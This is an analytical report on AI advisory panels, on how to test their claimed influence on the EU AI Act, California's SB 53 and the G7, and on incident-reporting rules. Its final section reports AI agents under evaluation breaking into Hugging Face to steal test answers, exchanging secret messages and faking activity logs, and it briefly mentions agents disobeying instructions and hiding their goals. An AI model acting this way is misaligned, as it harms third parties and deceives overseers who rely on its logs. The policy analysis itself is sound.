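The UN Panel is an example of how fast a large group can produce a report that no government has to approve. Its members first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report 120 days later, on 1 July. They held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Three people from the United Nations University helped with drafting and editing. They answered to the Panel on content and to the university only on administrative matters. Nine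 rapporteurs came from other parts of the UN, including its human rights office.

The members organised their findings into seven domains:

- the science of AI and where it is heading;
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture;
- economic effects;
- security, wider systems and the environment;
- human rights, information and democracy;
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety;
- management, governance and reliability.

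This range is much wider than that of the International AI Safety Report, and the Panel had to treat most subjects briefly to cover it in under 60 pages. Some of the findings are still useful to a government. The members counted over 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary company commitments, and found that users rarely measure whether they work. They also listed seven areas where they could not draw confident conclusions, including the effect of AI on jobs and how much it helps people who want to make biological weapons. An official deciding which research to fund could start with that list.

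The report shows signs of hurry. Several works appear more than once in its 386 numbered references, including the International AI Safety Report, which appears twice, and an OECD volume on school results, which appears three times. The repeats do no harm, but they suggest that nobody had time for a final check. More seriously, the members planned to consult outside experts more widely only after publication, so the text had less outside scrutiny than the International AI Safety Report.

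The members wrote frankly about both AI companies and governments. They stated that scientists cannot guarantee that AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) will obey instructions, and that evidence that they disobey is growing. They warned that governance without measurement could become symbolic.

The Panel's members were less open about their own disagreements. The disclaimer describes a broad consensus in which no member "is expected to endorse every single point". This is milder than the wording Tucker and colleagues quoted, but it does not identify who disagreed about what. The Panel did report disagreement in the research itself. For example, the members wrote that economists' productivity forecasts differ widely because they rest on different assumptions about how fast firms will adopt AI. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to set out competing positions with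 a stated level of confidence for each, and to publish summaries of its meetings and its replies to outside comments.

Readers also cannot tell who worked on which passage. The members praised AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In a section on open models, they listed Meta's Llama family and GigaChat, from the Russian bank Sberbank, citing a post on the bank's blog for GigaChat. Each of these three firms employs one member of the Panel. Almost any survey of the field would mention AlphaFold and Llama, and GigaChat appears in a long list of models from different countries. But the Panel could easily have added a line stating that the three members had stayed out of these passages.

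### How people received it

António Guterres welcomed the report at its launch, saying "We can no longer say we did not know" and telling governments not to wait (UN News, 2026). Five days later, the report was the scientific starting point for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, which drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

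The responses there were familiar. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Union stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline, while the United States sent a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A report that covered both safety and capacity could be useful to everyone without settling which should come first.

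Tanner and colleagues also describe a private discussion among specialists in late July. Some of them found the Panel's report helpful because it moved the UN's conversation beyond capacity to safety. They noticed that the UN report and the International AI Safety Report had reached similar conclusions about jobs, biological risks and personal autonomy.

The two groups may well be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they did not reach their conclusions separately. Bengio chairs one report and co-chairs the Panel behind the other, and two other Panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. The Panel also cites that report for one of its central ideas, the "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on thin evidence or wait until it may be too late.

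Some critics thought the Panel had been too kind to the companies. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights organisation, objected that the members had documented an enormous concentration of computing power and models in private firms, then described it as a "divide" between countries that training programmes could narrow. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration*, argued that the UN's own vision for AI would entrench the concentration. The members had partly addressed this objection by writing that the divide concerns the power to influence how AI develops as well as access to it. But a group that is not allowed to recommend policy has few ways to discuss breaking up or restraining a company.

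Tucker and colleagues complained that the Panel dwelt on the failings of largely untested governance frameworks and paid too little attention to laws already in force, such as the EU's AI Act and China's rules on generative AI. This is only partly fair, because the members did name binding legislation as part of a balanced approach, and they could not have reported results from the parts of the AI Act that did not yet apply.

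### What the Panel published next

The members had promised shorter briefs between annual reports, and suggested the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance as subjects. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Before covering those subjects, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued a brief on the incident on 21 September, which it announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The members found that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. They were more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they are doing. They separated the facts of the incident from speculation about later systems, and did not predict a severe loss of control.

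Governments would probably not have approved this brief, because it concerns the failings of a leading American company and the United States had voted against the Panel's appointment. To publish quickly, the members did less checking. They released the brief as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke had already pointed out that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

A second brief followed in November, on how countries can build their own capacity in AI. The members found that training the most advanced models is only one way to do it. Countries can also use existing systems, adapt open models or build narrower ones for particular tasks, as Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reported. The members added that investment is scarcest in data, the part that countries could reuse most. According to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*,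 they also found that people can bypass a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. The Panel stated that the choice of technology should follow from the problem, the resources and national priorities, which is effectively a recommendation, though one that no government is likely to oppose.

All three publications came out within days of a UN event. The July report preceded the Geneva dialogue, the September brief coincided with the General Assembly's week of leaders' speeches, and the November brief came just before a summit on AI safety in Barbados. Tucker and colleagues had worried that the Panel works to a political calendar it does not control. The dates support that concern, although a report is also more likely to be read if it appears when ministers are meeting. The next annual report is due before the second dialogue in May 2027. The members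 will have had much more time to review it, so a tight schedule will no longer explain gaps in their account of methods, interests and dissent.

### What a useful report discloses

Readers who don't know the experts can judge a report only by what the experts disclose. The Partnership's annual reports for 2022 and 2023 are a good test of how much experts will disclose, because their writers did not need every government's permission to disclose information.

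- *Who asked the question.* The 2022 report does reasonably well. The experts explained that the founding governments had created the four groups and that the groups were responding to priorities set by the council.
- *How the writers reached their conclusions.* In 2022 they stated that they had worked from the four groups' reports, and referred readers to those for details. The summary lists recommendations under four themes but does not explain how the editorial committee chose or ranked them.
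- *Who paid, how much and on what conditions.* In her foreword to the 2022 report, Shields thanked the Montreal and Paris centres for their "generous counsel and support". She did not mention there that Canada and France funded them.
- *Who the authors are and what interests they have.* The 2023 report gives the experts' breakdown by sex and sector, but such percentages cannot show whether a particular expert had a stake in a particular recommendation.
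- *Where the members disagreed.* The 2022 summary presents every recommendation as the joint view of the experts, without showing how many supported it. A survey like the pandemic subgroup's in 2020 would have been a cheap way to collect this information.
- *What reviewers objected to.* The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments together with the authors' replies, so anyone can see which objections the authors rejected and why. This is a great deal of work for a volunteer group, but a page on the main objections would be manageable.
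- *What happened to earlier advice.* The experts gave 16 pages of the 2022 report to the delivery and impact of their projects, and in 2023 they counted the projects delivered. A count of projects does not tell a reader which governments accepted, rejected or ignored a recommendation. A short table of past recommendations, with the reply and the current state of each, would have shown governments which of their answers were still missing.

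## Tracing whether a report changed policy

A law can resemble an expert group's recommendation for reasons other than the group's influence, though such a resemblance is the easiest evidence to offer sponsors who want to know whether the group's work had any effect. Experts and officials often read the same research, and experts sometimes recommend a measure that lawmakers have already drafted. Lawmakers may also hear the same idea from several organisations within a few months, and each can later claim the credit.

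### How to test a claim of influence

Five checks help to separate influence from coincidence:

1. Compare the texts. Put the recommendation beside the law and look for features that few other people proposed. It means little that both favour transparency. An unusual definition or a copied sentence means much more, and so does a recommendation that lawmakers visibly edited.
2. Check the dates against every draft of the law, not only the final one. A report cannot have caused wording that lawmakers agreed on before they could have seen it. Dates can refute a claim of influence, but they cannot prove one.
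3. Find the contact between the experts and the people who wrote the law. Witness lists, lobbying registers and acknowledgements often record it. A meeting shows that the advice could have reached lawmakers, not that they took it.
4. Look for confirmation from the lawmakers' side, such as an official memorandum or a negotiator's account. Lawmakers have their own reasons for crediting experts, because a decision looks less political when scientists seem to have asked for it.
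5. Ask what would have happened anyway. Earlier bills, foreign laws and rival proposals give some idea. This is the hardest check, since nobody can repeat a negotiation without the report.

A report can also have an effect without supplying any wording. It may draw attention to a problem, give a minister political cover for a decision already taken, or persuade officials to drop a bad idea. Dropped ideas leave almost no trace in the law, so these checks will tend to underestimate the influence of groups that mainly prevent mistakes.

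### The proposal for detection tools

The Partnership's most specific claim of influence is about its social media project. Its web page *Working Group on Responsible AI* describes the project's 2023 work as influential in the development of the EU's AI Act and the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's talks on advanced AI. The claim probably refers to a proposal by the project's leaders, Alistair Knott of Victoria University of Wellington and Dino Pedreschi of the University of Pisa. Their 14 co-authors included Bengio, Chatila and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

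Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023), in *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms*, argued that readers would soon be unable to tell whether a person or a machine had written a text. They wanted the law to require developers to demonstrate a reliable way of detecting the output of any new state-of-the-art model before releasing it. Developers would also have to offer the public a free tool for checking whether the model had written all or part of a text.

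Companies could choose the method. They could hide a statistical pattern, known as a watermark, in the text, or look for features typical of machine writing. They could also keep a log of everything their model generated and compare suspicious texts with it, as plagiarism software does. The experts thought a log would work better against users who paraphrase a text to disguise its origin.

They cited as a precedent OpenAI's staged release of its GPT-2 model in 2019, when researchers tested detectors before the company published the full version. The detectors were around 95 per cent accurate for texts of about 200 words, but as low as 74 per cent for versions of the model adapted to a particular subject.

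In October 2023 the experts published a revised proposal, *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023), in an academic journal. They now wanted the rule to cover any model intended for public use. They based their argument less on a general right to know who wrote something and more on the practical needs of teachers, employers and content moderators. They also advised lawmakers not to name any particular detection method, because the technology would change.

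Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to ensure that output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026) quotes the main provisions, which compare with the experts' proposal as follows:

| | Experts' proposal of October 2023 | Article 50(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Developers of generative models for public use | Providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text |
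| What they must do | Demonstrate a reliable detector before release | Mark the output and make it detectable |
| Which method | Any that works against current attempts at evasion | Any that is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible |
| Free public tool | Required | Not mentioned |

Both texts make the company that builds the generator responsible for detection, instead of relying on whoever spreads the content. Both also cover text, whereas the watermarking promises that large AI companies had made to the White House that July covered only sound and pictures.

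But the Act leaves out the two most distinctive parts of the proposal, the demonstration before release and the free tool. It also requires providers to mark their output, so a company that only kept a log would satisfy the experts' rule but probably not Article 50(2).

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 133*, an explanatory paragraph that accompanies the Act's articles, justifies the duty by the growing difficulty of recognising synthetic content and the risk of manipulation, fraud and impersonation. Almost anybody would have given these reasons in 2023, so they are little evidence of the experts' influence. The recital's list of suitable techniques is better evidence, because it includes logging, which far fewer people were promoting than watermarks. Knott and his co-authors had written that logging deserved more attention, but they had taken the idea from other researchers, so lawmakers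 could have found it without them.

### What the dates allow

The EU's negotiators had a long head start on the experts. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) gives the official chronology, which fits together with the experts' publications like this:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
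| 11 May 2023 | Two committees of the European Parliament agree on duties for developers of foundation models |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position and begins three-way talks with the Council and the Commission |
| July 2023 | The Partnership publishes the experts' proposal |
| 24 October 2023 | The fourth round of talks ends without agreement on foundation models |
| 28 October 2023 | The experts' revised proposal appears |
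| 28 November 2023 | The Council's presidency circulates a draft duty to make output detectable |
| 6 December 2023 | The fifth round of talks begins |

The committee date comes from Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023).

In June, Parliament added a recital stating that generative models should be transparent about their content being machine-made. Knott and colleagues published their report in July, so it cannot have prompted the recital, and they did not claim that it had. They wrote that the recital appeared to refer to "the kind of detection mechanisms we are calling for here". By October they were making the stronger claim that Parliament "has made some reference to our proposal".

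Members of Parliament may have received an early draft before the vote, because the experts had shown drafts to colleagues. But neither paper mentions when anyone in Parliament received one. Without that date, the October sentence is only the experts' interpretation of a recital that does not name them.

The experts have a stronger case that they influenced what happened after October. In their revised paper, they asked lawmakers to move the idea from the recital, which imposes no duty by itself, into the Act's articles, and suggested Article 28b or Article 52. The Spanish presidency presented draft duties for foundation models on 5 November, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*. On 28 November, the Council of the European Union included an article with nearly the final wording on marking and detection in a further note to national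 governments. The duty ended up in the transparency article, which was Article 52 in the drafts and became Article 50 when lawyers renumbered the Act.

Lawmakers made the change a month after the experts requested it in print. But the presidency explained its draft differently, saying that it had merged the positions of Parliament and the Council and considered recent comments from national governments. Article 52 was also the obvious place for such a duty because it already dealt with telling people about AI.

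### Contact, confirmation and rival claims

The experts had contact with the people working on the law. In their October paper, Knott and colleagues thanked Lucilla Sioli's group at the European Commission for useful discussions. Sioli's directorate had prepared the original AI Act, and the Commission took part in the three-way talks. The acknowledgement doesn't show what the officials thought of the proposal or whether they passed it on.

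Kai Zenner, who worked on the Act as an adviser in the European Parliament, gave another reason for the article's general wording in Bird & Bird's interview *AI Act in progress*. He said the negotiators settled for a general principle because they could not agree on how to treat labelling, watermarking and other techniques. The experts had also wanted the law to avoid naming a method, but Zenner attributed the wording to this deadlock. His explanation does not address who first suggested detection.

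Souverain (2025) writes in *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* that a French committee on digital ethics was the first to propose watermarks for AI-written text, in a 2023 opinion, and that the idea then passed through the G7 into the AI Act. He gives this history in a single sentence and offers no evidence that one body took the idea from another, so his claim is no better supported than the Partnership's.

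Neither group was the first to call for marking AI output. The Partnership's experts noted that a 2022 Chinese law already required companies to attach symbols to content their systems had generated. They also cited a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a pause in AI development and for watermarking systems. With so many people asking for the same thing, the EU would very probably have adopted some duty to mark AI output without the Partnership. The experts may have helped to keep text within the duty's scope, or to turn a recital into an article, but this is a plausible guess.

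In June 2026, independent academics working with more than 100 organisations completed a code of practice on how companies can comply with Article 50(2). According to an article on Verfassungsblog, under the code companies should make detection available to the public free of charge, and may restrict access only for watermarks in free-form text. This is closer to the 2023 proposal for a free public tool than the Act is. But the article does not link the code to the proposal, and a public detector is a fairly natural idea once the law requires output to be detectable.

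Paul Friedl, who wrote the article, thinks it is a mistake to give the general public access to detectors for photos, video and audio, because someone spreading disinformation can keep altering a fake until the detector no longer recognises it. The Partnership's experts had foreseen this problem and suggested limiting how often anyone could use the tool. Even if someone proved that the experts had influenced the code, it would still be unclear whether they had improved it.

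### The G7 and the American order

The Partnership's claim about the G7 has some initial support. Its experts gave their response to the G7 in Kyoto in October 2023, three weeks before the G7 published a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. In the code, the G7 asks these companies to develop ways of authenticating content, and tools that let users check whether a particular item came from the company's system. The experts had proposed a similar tool.

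The wording is even closer to the promises that seven American companies had made to the White House in July, which also included developing tools to determine whether their system had created a particular piece of content. G7 officials almost certainly knew that text, since the United States was helping to negotiate the code. The experts may have added support for the idea in Kyoto, but the phrase probably came from the White House commitments.

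In the Partnership's 2023 annual report, Inma Martinez claimed more broadly that some of the experts' solutions had gone before the US Congress and the European Commission, and had "been incorporated into Executive Orders and AI directives". She did not say which solutions or which orders. President Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI did tell officials to study how to label and detect synthetic content, but again the companies' promises are the more obvious source. Her claim is too vague to check, and sponsors should give it no weight until someone supplies a clause and a date.

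### The High-Level Expert Group and "ethics washing"

The European Commission appointed the High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018, almost three years before it proposed a law on AI. The group had 52 members from companies, universities and civil society, and Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, chaired it. It published a draft of its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in December 2018 and the final version on 8 April 2019. The guidelines set out seven requirements that companies could follow voluntarily.

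Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and member of the group, attacked the guidelines in the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel on the day they came out, describing them as "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He complained that only four of the 52 members were specialists in ethics and that industry dominated the group. He called the result "ethics washing", meaning that companies organise debates about ethics to reassure the public and delay or prevent binding regulation.

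Metzinger's main evidence was what had happened to the "red lines", a list of things that nobody in Europe should be allowed to do with AI. He and a colleague had spent months drafting it. The list included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and systems that people can no longer understand or control. According to Metzinger, the chair asked him in a friendly way to take out the word "non-negotiable", and other members, many of them from industry, then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". The published text uses the phrase "critical concerns" instead.

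The published drafts support part of this account. In December 2018 the members admitted that they had not agreed on how concerning the listed practices were. The drafts do not show who objected or why, so the claim about industry pressure rests mainly on Metzinger's word, though he was present at the discussions. Despite his criticism, he considered the guidelines the best of their kind in the world.

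The reply to Metzinger is that the voluntary requirements later became the basis for law. In February 2020 the Commission used them in a white paper on regulating AI, noting that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. When it proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it wrote in the explanatory memorandum that the minimum requirements for high-risk systems derived from the group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. A recital in the final Act also mentions the guidelines and all seven requirements.

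The requirements did not all do equally well:

| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Where it went in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | An article of its own (14) |
| Technical robustness and safety | Articles on risk management (9) and on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15) |
| Privacy and data governance | An article on data quality (10), with privacy mostly left to existing law |
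| Transparency | Articles on documentation, record-keeping and information for users (11 to 13), and Article 50 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Mainly checks for bias in data, within Article 10 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly voluntary codes of conduct |
| Accountability | Spread across several duties |

The Commission turned the more technical requirements into articles and left most of the social and environmental ones voluntary. This may be because an engineer or auditor can check whether a system keeps records but would struggle to check whether it is good for society. Companies would also have resisted broad social duties more strongly.

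The red lines also had mixed results. In June 2019, less than three months after Metzinger's article, the same group published a second report with 33 policy recommendations. The group called for a ban on scoring individuals on a mass scale and advised the Commission to regulate AI according to risk. The AI Act does both, although its ban on social scoring has conditions. The Act excludes military systems, including autonomous weapons, and contains no general ban on AI that people cannot understand or control. Metzinger's protest may have helped bring the scoring ban back, since the dates fit and he was still a member, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

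The group's advice could easily reach the people drafting the law, because the Commission department that ran the group's secretariat also prepared the Act. This makes the Commission's acknowledgement more credible than a courtesy to outsiders would be. But a memorandum is partly advocacy, and the Commission had an interest in showing that it had consulted widely for two years.

The EU would probably have passed an AI law even without its expert group. Ursula von der Leyen promised one in July 2019 while seeking Parliament's support to become president of the Commission. The OECD had adopted principles that May with many of the same themes, such as transparency and robustness. Many of the Act's procedures, including the assessments that companies must complete before selling a high-risk system, come from older EU rules on product safety. The expert group's main contribution was a list of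 subjects that officials could build on when they had to write requirements quickly.

Metzinger's account of how the guidelines lost their firmest language holds up fairly well, but his prediction that ethics would replace regulation was wrong. Although some of the companies involved may have hoped for delay, the Commission proposed binding rules about two years after his article and based them partly on the text he criticised.

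### California's working group and SB 53

The California case began on 29 September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and would have let the state's attorney general sue them. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, and he asked for rules with a firmer basis in evidence.

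On the same day he announced that three scholars would advise the state: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published a draft in March 2025 and the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June. The working group set out principles and discussed the choices lawmakers would face. It stated that it was not arguing for or against any particular bill.

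In February 2025, before the working group's draft came out, Wiener's new bill, SB 53, contained protections for whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster. In early July, about three weeks after the final report, he added requirements for companies to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and said he was putting the working group's recommendations into effect. Newsom signed the amended bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

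The texts can be compared subject by subject:

| Subject | Working group's advice | SB 53 as signed | Already in SB 1047? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Companies should disclose more about safety, security and testing | Large developers publish a safety framework, and reports when they release models | Yes |
| Incidents | Developers must report to government, and users may | Developers must report to the state's emergency office, and the public may | Only the developers' duty |
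| Whistleblowers | Consider covering dangers that break no law, and people such as contractors | Covers catastrophic dangers, but only for employees who work on these risks | Yes, with wider coverage |
| Outside assessment | Encourage it and protect independent researchers from legal threats | Developers describe their use of outside assessors | Yes, as compulsory audits |
| Which companies | Do not rely on one measure, and keep thresholds up to date | Computing power and revenue, with a yearly review | Computing power and training cost |

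The clearest sign of influence is in the findings, the opening statements in which California's legislators explain a law. The legislators name the working group there and credit it with sound principles for AI policy. Several findings repeat the report's principles almost word for word. The report lists whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key instruments for increasing transparency, and the legislators adopted that sentence but left out third-party evaluations.

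This edit fits what happened to the bill. Wiener's July version would have required large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2030, but the legislature removed the requirement before passing the bill. The report had also recommended protecting independent researchers who test models for safety flaws, and SB 53 gives them no such protection. Legislators accepted the advice on disclosure and reporting but dropped much of what would have let outsiders verify companies' disclosures. They credited the working group as a whole, so a reader who saw only the findings might not notice what they left out.

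There is also plenty of confirmation from the lawmakers' side. Wiener credited the report when he amended the bill, and the governor's office did so when Newsom signed it. Both men had reasons to credit it. Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill of Wiener's, and would have found it awkward to reject a second one based on advice from his own panel. Citing the report also let Newsom show that he had waited for evidence before acting. Their statements may exaggerate how much the report changed their minds, but a report can also influence policy by giving a governor a reason to sign.

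The experts are harder to credit with SB 53's content, because most of its main elements were already in SB 1047. It even selects companies by computing power and revenue, which does little to meet Newsom's complaint about regulating by size. The biggest difference is that Wiener dropped parts of SB 1047, above all the duty to take reasonable care. The report's emphasis on transparency gave this narrower approach credibility, but Wiener also knew that the stricter bill had failed.

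Other pressures also favored a transparency law. Several leading companies had promised at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, so a legal duty to do so added little to their existing commitments. New York's legislature passed a bill on frontier AI in June 2025. Without the working group, California might well have passed a transparency law anyway, though probably later and perhaps without the provision that lets members of the public report incidents.

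### How the cases compare

| | The Partnership's detection proposal | EU High-Level Expert Group | California working group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for the advice | The experts chose the subject within their project | The European Commission | The governor |
| Was a bill pending? | Yes, and late in negotiations | No | Yes, in a narrower form |
| How specific was the advice? | One detailed rule | Seven broad requirements, later 33 recommendations | Principles and options |
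| Who confirms the influence? | The experts and the Partnership | The Commission, and the Act itself | The bill's author, the governor's office and the law itself |
| What would have happened anyway? | Probably a similar duty to mark content | Probably a law on similar subjects | Possibly a similar law, but later |
| Strength of the evidence | Weak | Strong | Strongest |

California ranks first because the first four checks all give clear results. Legislators copied and edited the report's sentences, the important amendments followed within weeks, and both the bill's author and the governor's office credited the experts. The High-Level Expert Group is a close second. The Commission named the group's guidelines as a source, but it spent two years on the requirements and combined them with other material, so it is harder to tell which words came from the experts.

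This ranking reflects the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. The European group may well have had the larger effect, because it wrote before there was a bill and helped decide which subjects the law would cover. The Californian experts became involved after legislators had debated most of the options, and made it easier to choose among them.

The Partnership's claim has much weaker support than the other two. The experts had a clear proposal and contact with the Commission, and part of what they wanted did become law. But all the evidence connecting the proposal to the Act comes from the experts or their organisation, and each similarity between the two has good alternative explanations.

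The Partnership had given the most specific advice, so being specific was evidently not enough. Specific advice does make influence easier to trace, since a detailed rule is easier to recognise in a law than a general principle. The more successful groups each had a client with power over the result. The Commission alone can propose most EU laws, and the governor of California can veto a bill. Knott and his colleagues had to persuade negotiators who had not asked for their help and were already working from three rival texts. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but a group that wants to affect legislation would be sensible to find out who will draft it before choosing a subject.

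The Partnership could still easily strengthen its claim by publishing the date the experts first sent their proposal to Brussels, the name of the office that received it and any reply. If the proposal reached Parliament before May 2023, the experts' remark about the recital would be much more convincing.

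## What binding rules add to expert advice

A company can ignore expert advice it disagrees with, but it has to obey a law, get it changed or risk a penalty. This difference matters most when a company has reasons to keep quiet, as it often does after an AI incident. The developer usually knows first what went wrong and has the most to lose by admitting it. Expert groups and legislators have both worked on incident reporting in detail, so it is a good subject for comparing them.

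### Reporting by choice

The OECD's expert group on AI incidents began by defining its terms, and the OECD published the definitions in May 2024. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or labour rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The term covers near misses, which investigators can learn from before anyone gets hurt.

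In February 2025 the OECD added a common reporting framework, a list of 29 details for describing an incident, such as what happened, which system was involved and who was harmed. Using the framework is voluntary, but anyone who does must provide seven of the details. It helps officials in different countries compare the reports they receive. The OECD also runs a public incident monitor based on news stories, so it misses incidents that journalists don't cover.

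The G7's voluntary reporting framework, also launched in February 2025, grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process. Companies answer a seven-part questionnaire about how they manage the risks of advanced AI, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations had published reports by mid-2025. Because they volunteered, the most careful companies may be overrepresented. In the part on incident management, companies describe their procedures but do not have to list any incidents.

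### What California and New York count as an incident

The California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) after the state's expert working group had reported, and the law has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

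New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. That period starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore cannot easily delay its report by saying that it is still investigating.

Both laws define a critical safety incident as any of four events:

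- Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or removes them without permission, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- People lose control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

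Both laws define "catastrophic risk" narrowly. It covers a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over USD 1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escaping control. An AI system that wrongly denied loans to thousands of people would fall under the OECD's definition if it breached their rights, but not under either law.

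According to a California Assembly analysis, late amendments to California's bill limited some types of incident to those that actually cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from USD 10 million to USD 1 million.

The laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Large developers, those with annual revenue above USD 500 million, have further duties, such as publishing a safety framework and following it. Every developer above the computing threshold must report incidents, but the penalty clauses cover only large developers, so a start-up that concealed an incident would break the law without risking the fine.

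| | OECD framework | Hiroshima framework | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone who chooses to | Developers that choose to | Developers of the largest models | The same, for models with a link to New York |
| What they report | Incidents and hazards of all kinds | How they manage risks | Four types of critical safety incident | The same four types |
| Normal deadline | None | None | 15 days | 72 hours |
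| Who receives the report | Any body that adopts the framework | The OECD | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | None | None | USD 1 million per violation | USD 1 million, then USD 3 million for each later violation |
| Who can read it | Depends on the body | The public | Officials and legislators | Officials |

### A deadline, an authority, a penalty and a court

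A binding deadline turns a late report into a violation, so officials don't have to argue about how long a company should reasonably have taken. Naming an authority makes somebody responsible for reading the report. In New York, large developers must also file a statement with a new office, giving three contacts and details of their main owners. The office can fine them USD 1,000 for each day the statement is missing.

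The penalty is small for the companies concerned. A fine of USD 1 million is 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which a company counts as large, and a far smaller share of the biggest developers' revenue. The penalty may still have some effect, because a company could lose customers if a court finds that it hid a dangerous incident.

Only each state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. This protects companies from large numbers of private lawsuits, but it also makes enforcement depend on one office's priorities. In California, employees who work on these risks can sue their employer themselves if it punishes them for reporting a danger.

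Both laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that exaggerates its precautions in the Hiroshima questionnaire mainly risks embarrassment, although ordinary consumer law might apply. If it exaggerates them in its SB 53 disclosures, the state can seek a fine.

### A break-in that nobody had to report

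SB 53 faced its first serious test within months. In June and July 2026, OpenAI's agents exploited a software flaw during an internal evaluation, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, in effect to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 agents found a message board and left one another secret messages there, and 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

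According to the state, the company did not have to report this under SB 53. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" (hearing transcript, CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026).

This is easy to understand for the three types of incident that require harm, since there were no reports of deaths, injuries or a billion dollars in damage. The fourth type is less clear, because independent researchers found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, as Mission Local also reported. The law excludes deception only in tests designed to provoke it, whereas OpenAI was testing hacking skills. A regulator could have argued that faked logs and a real break-in showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. But the developer judges this first, and the law's wording gives it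 plenty of room to decide that it need not report.

Under the OECD's definitions, the break-in was at least a hazard and very probably an incident. The voluntary system would have covered the break-in, which the binding system missed, but only if OpenAI had chosen to use the voluntary system.

Legislators learned about the break-in because companies volunteered the information. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. Meta also disclosed an incident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said this openness was probably more helpful than anything the state would receive under SB 53.

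But companies that disclose voluntarily can set the terms. OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research examine 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities as early as May. The researchers agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an earlier, undisclosed incident in which agents had hijacked a German website.

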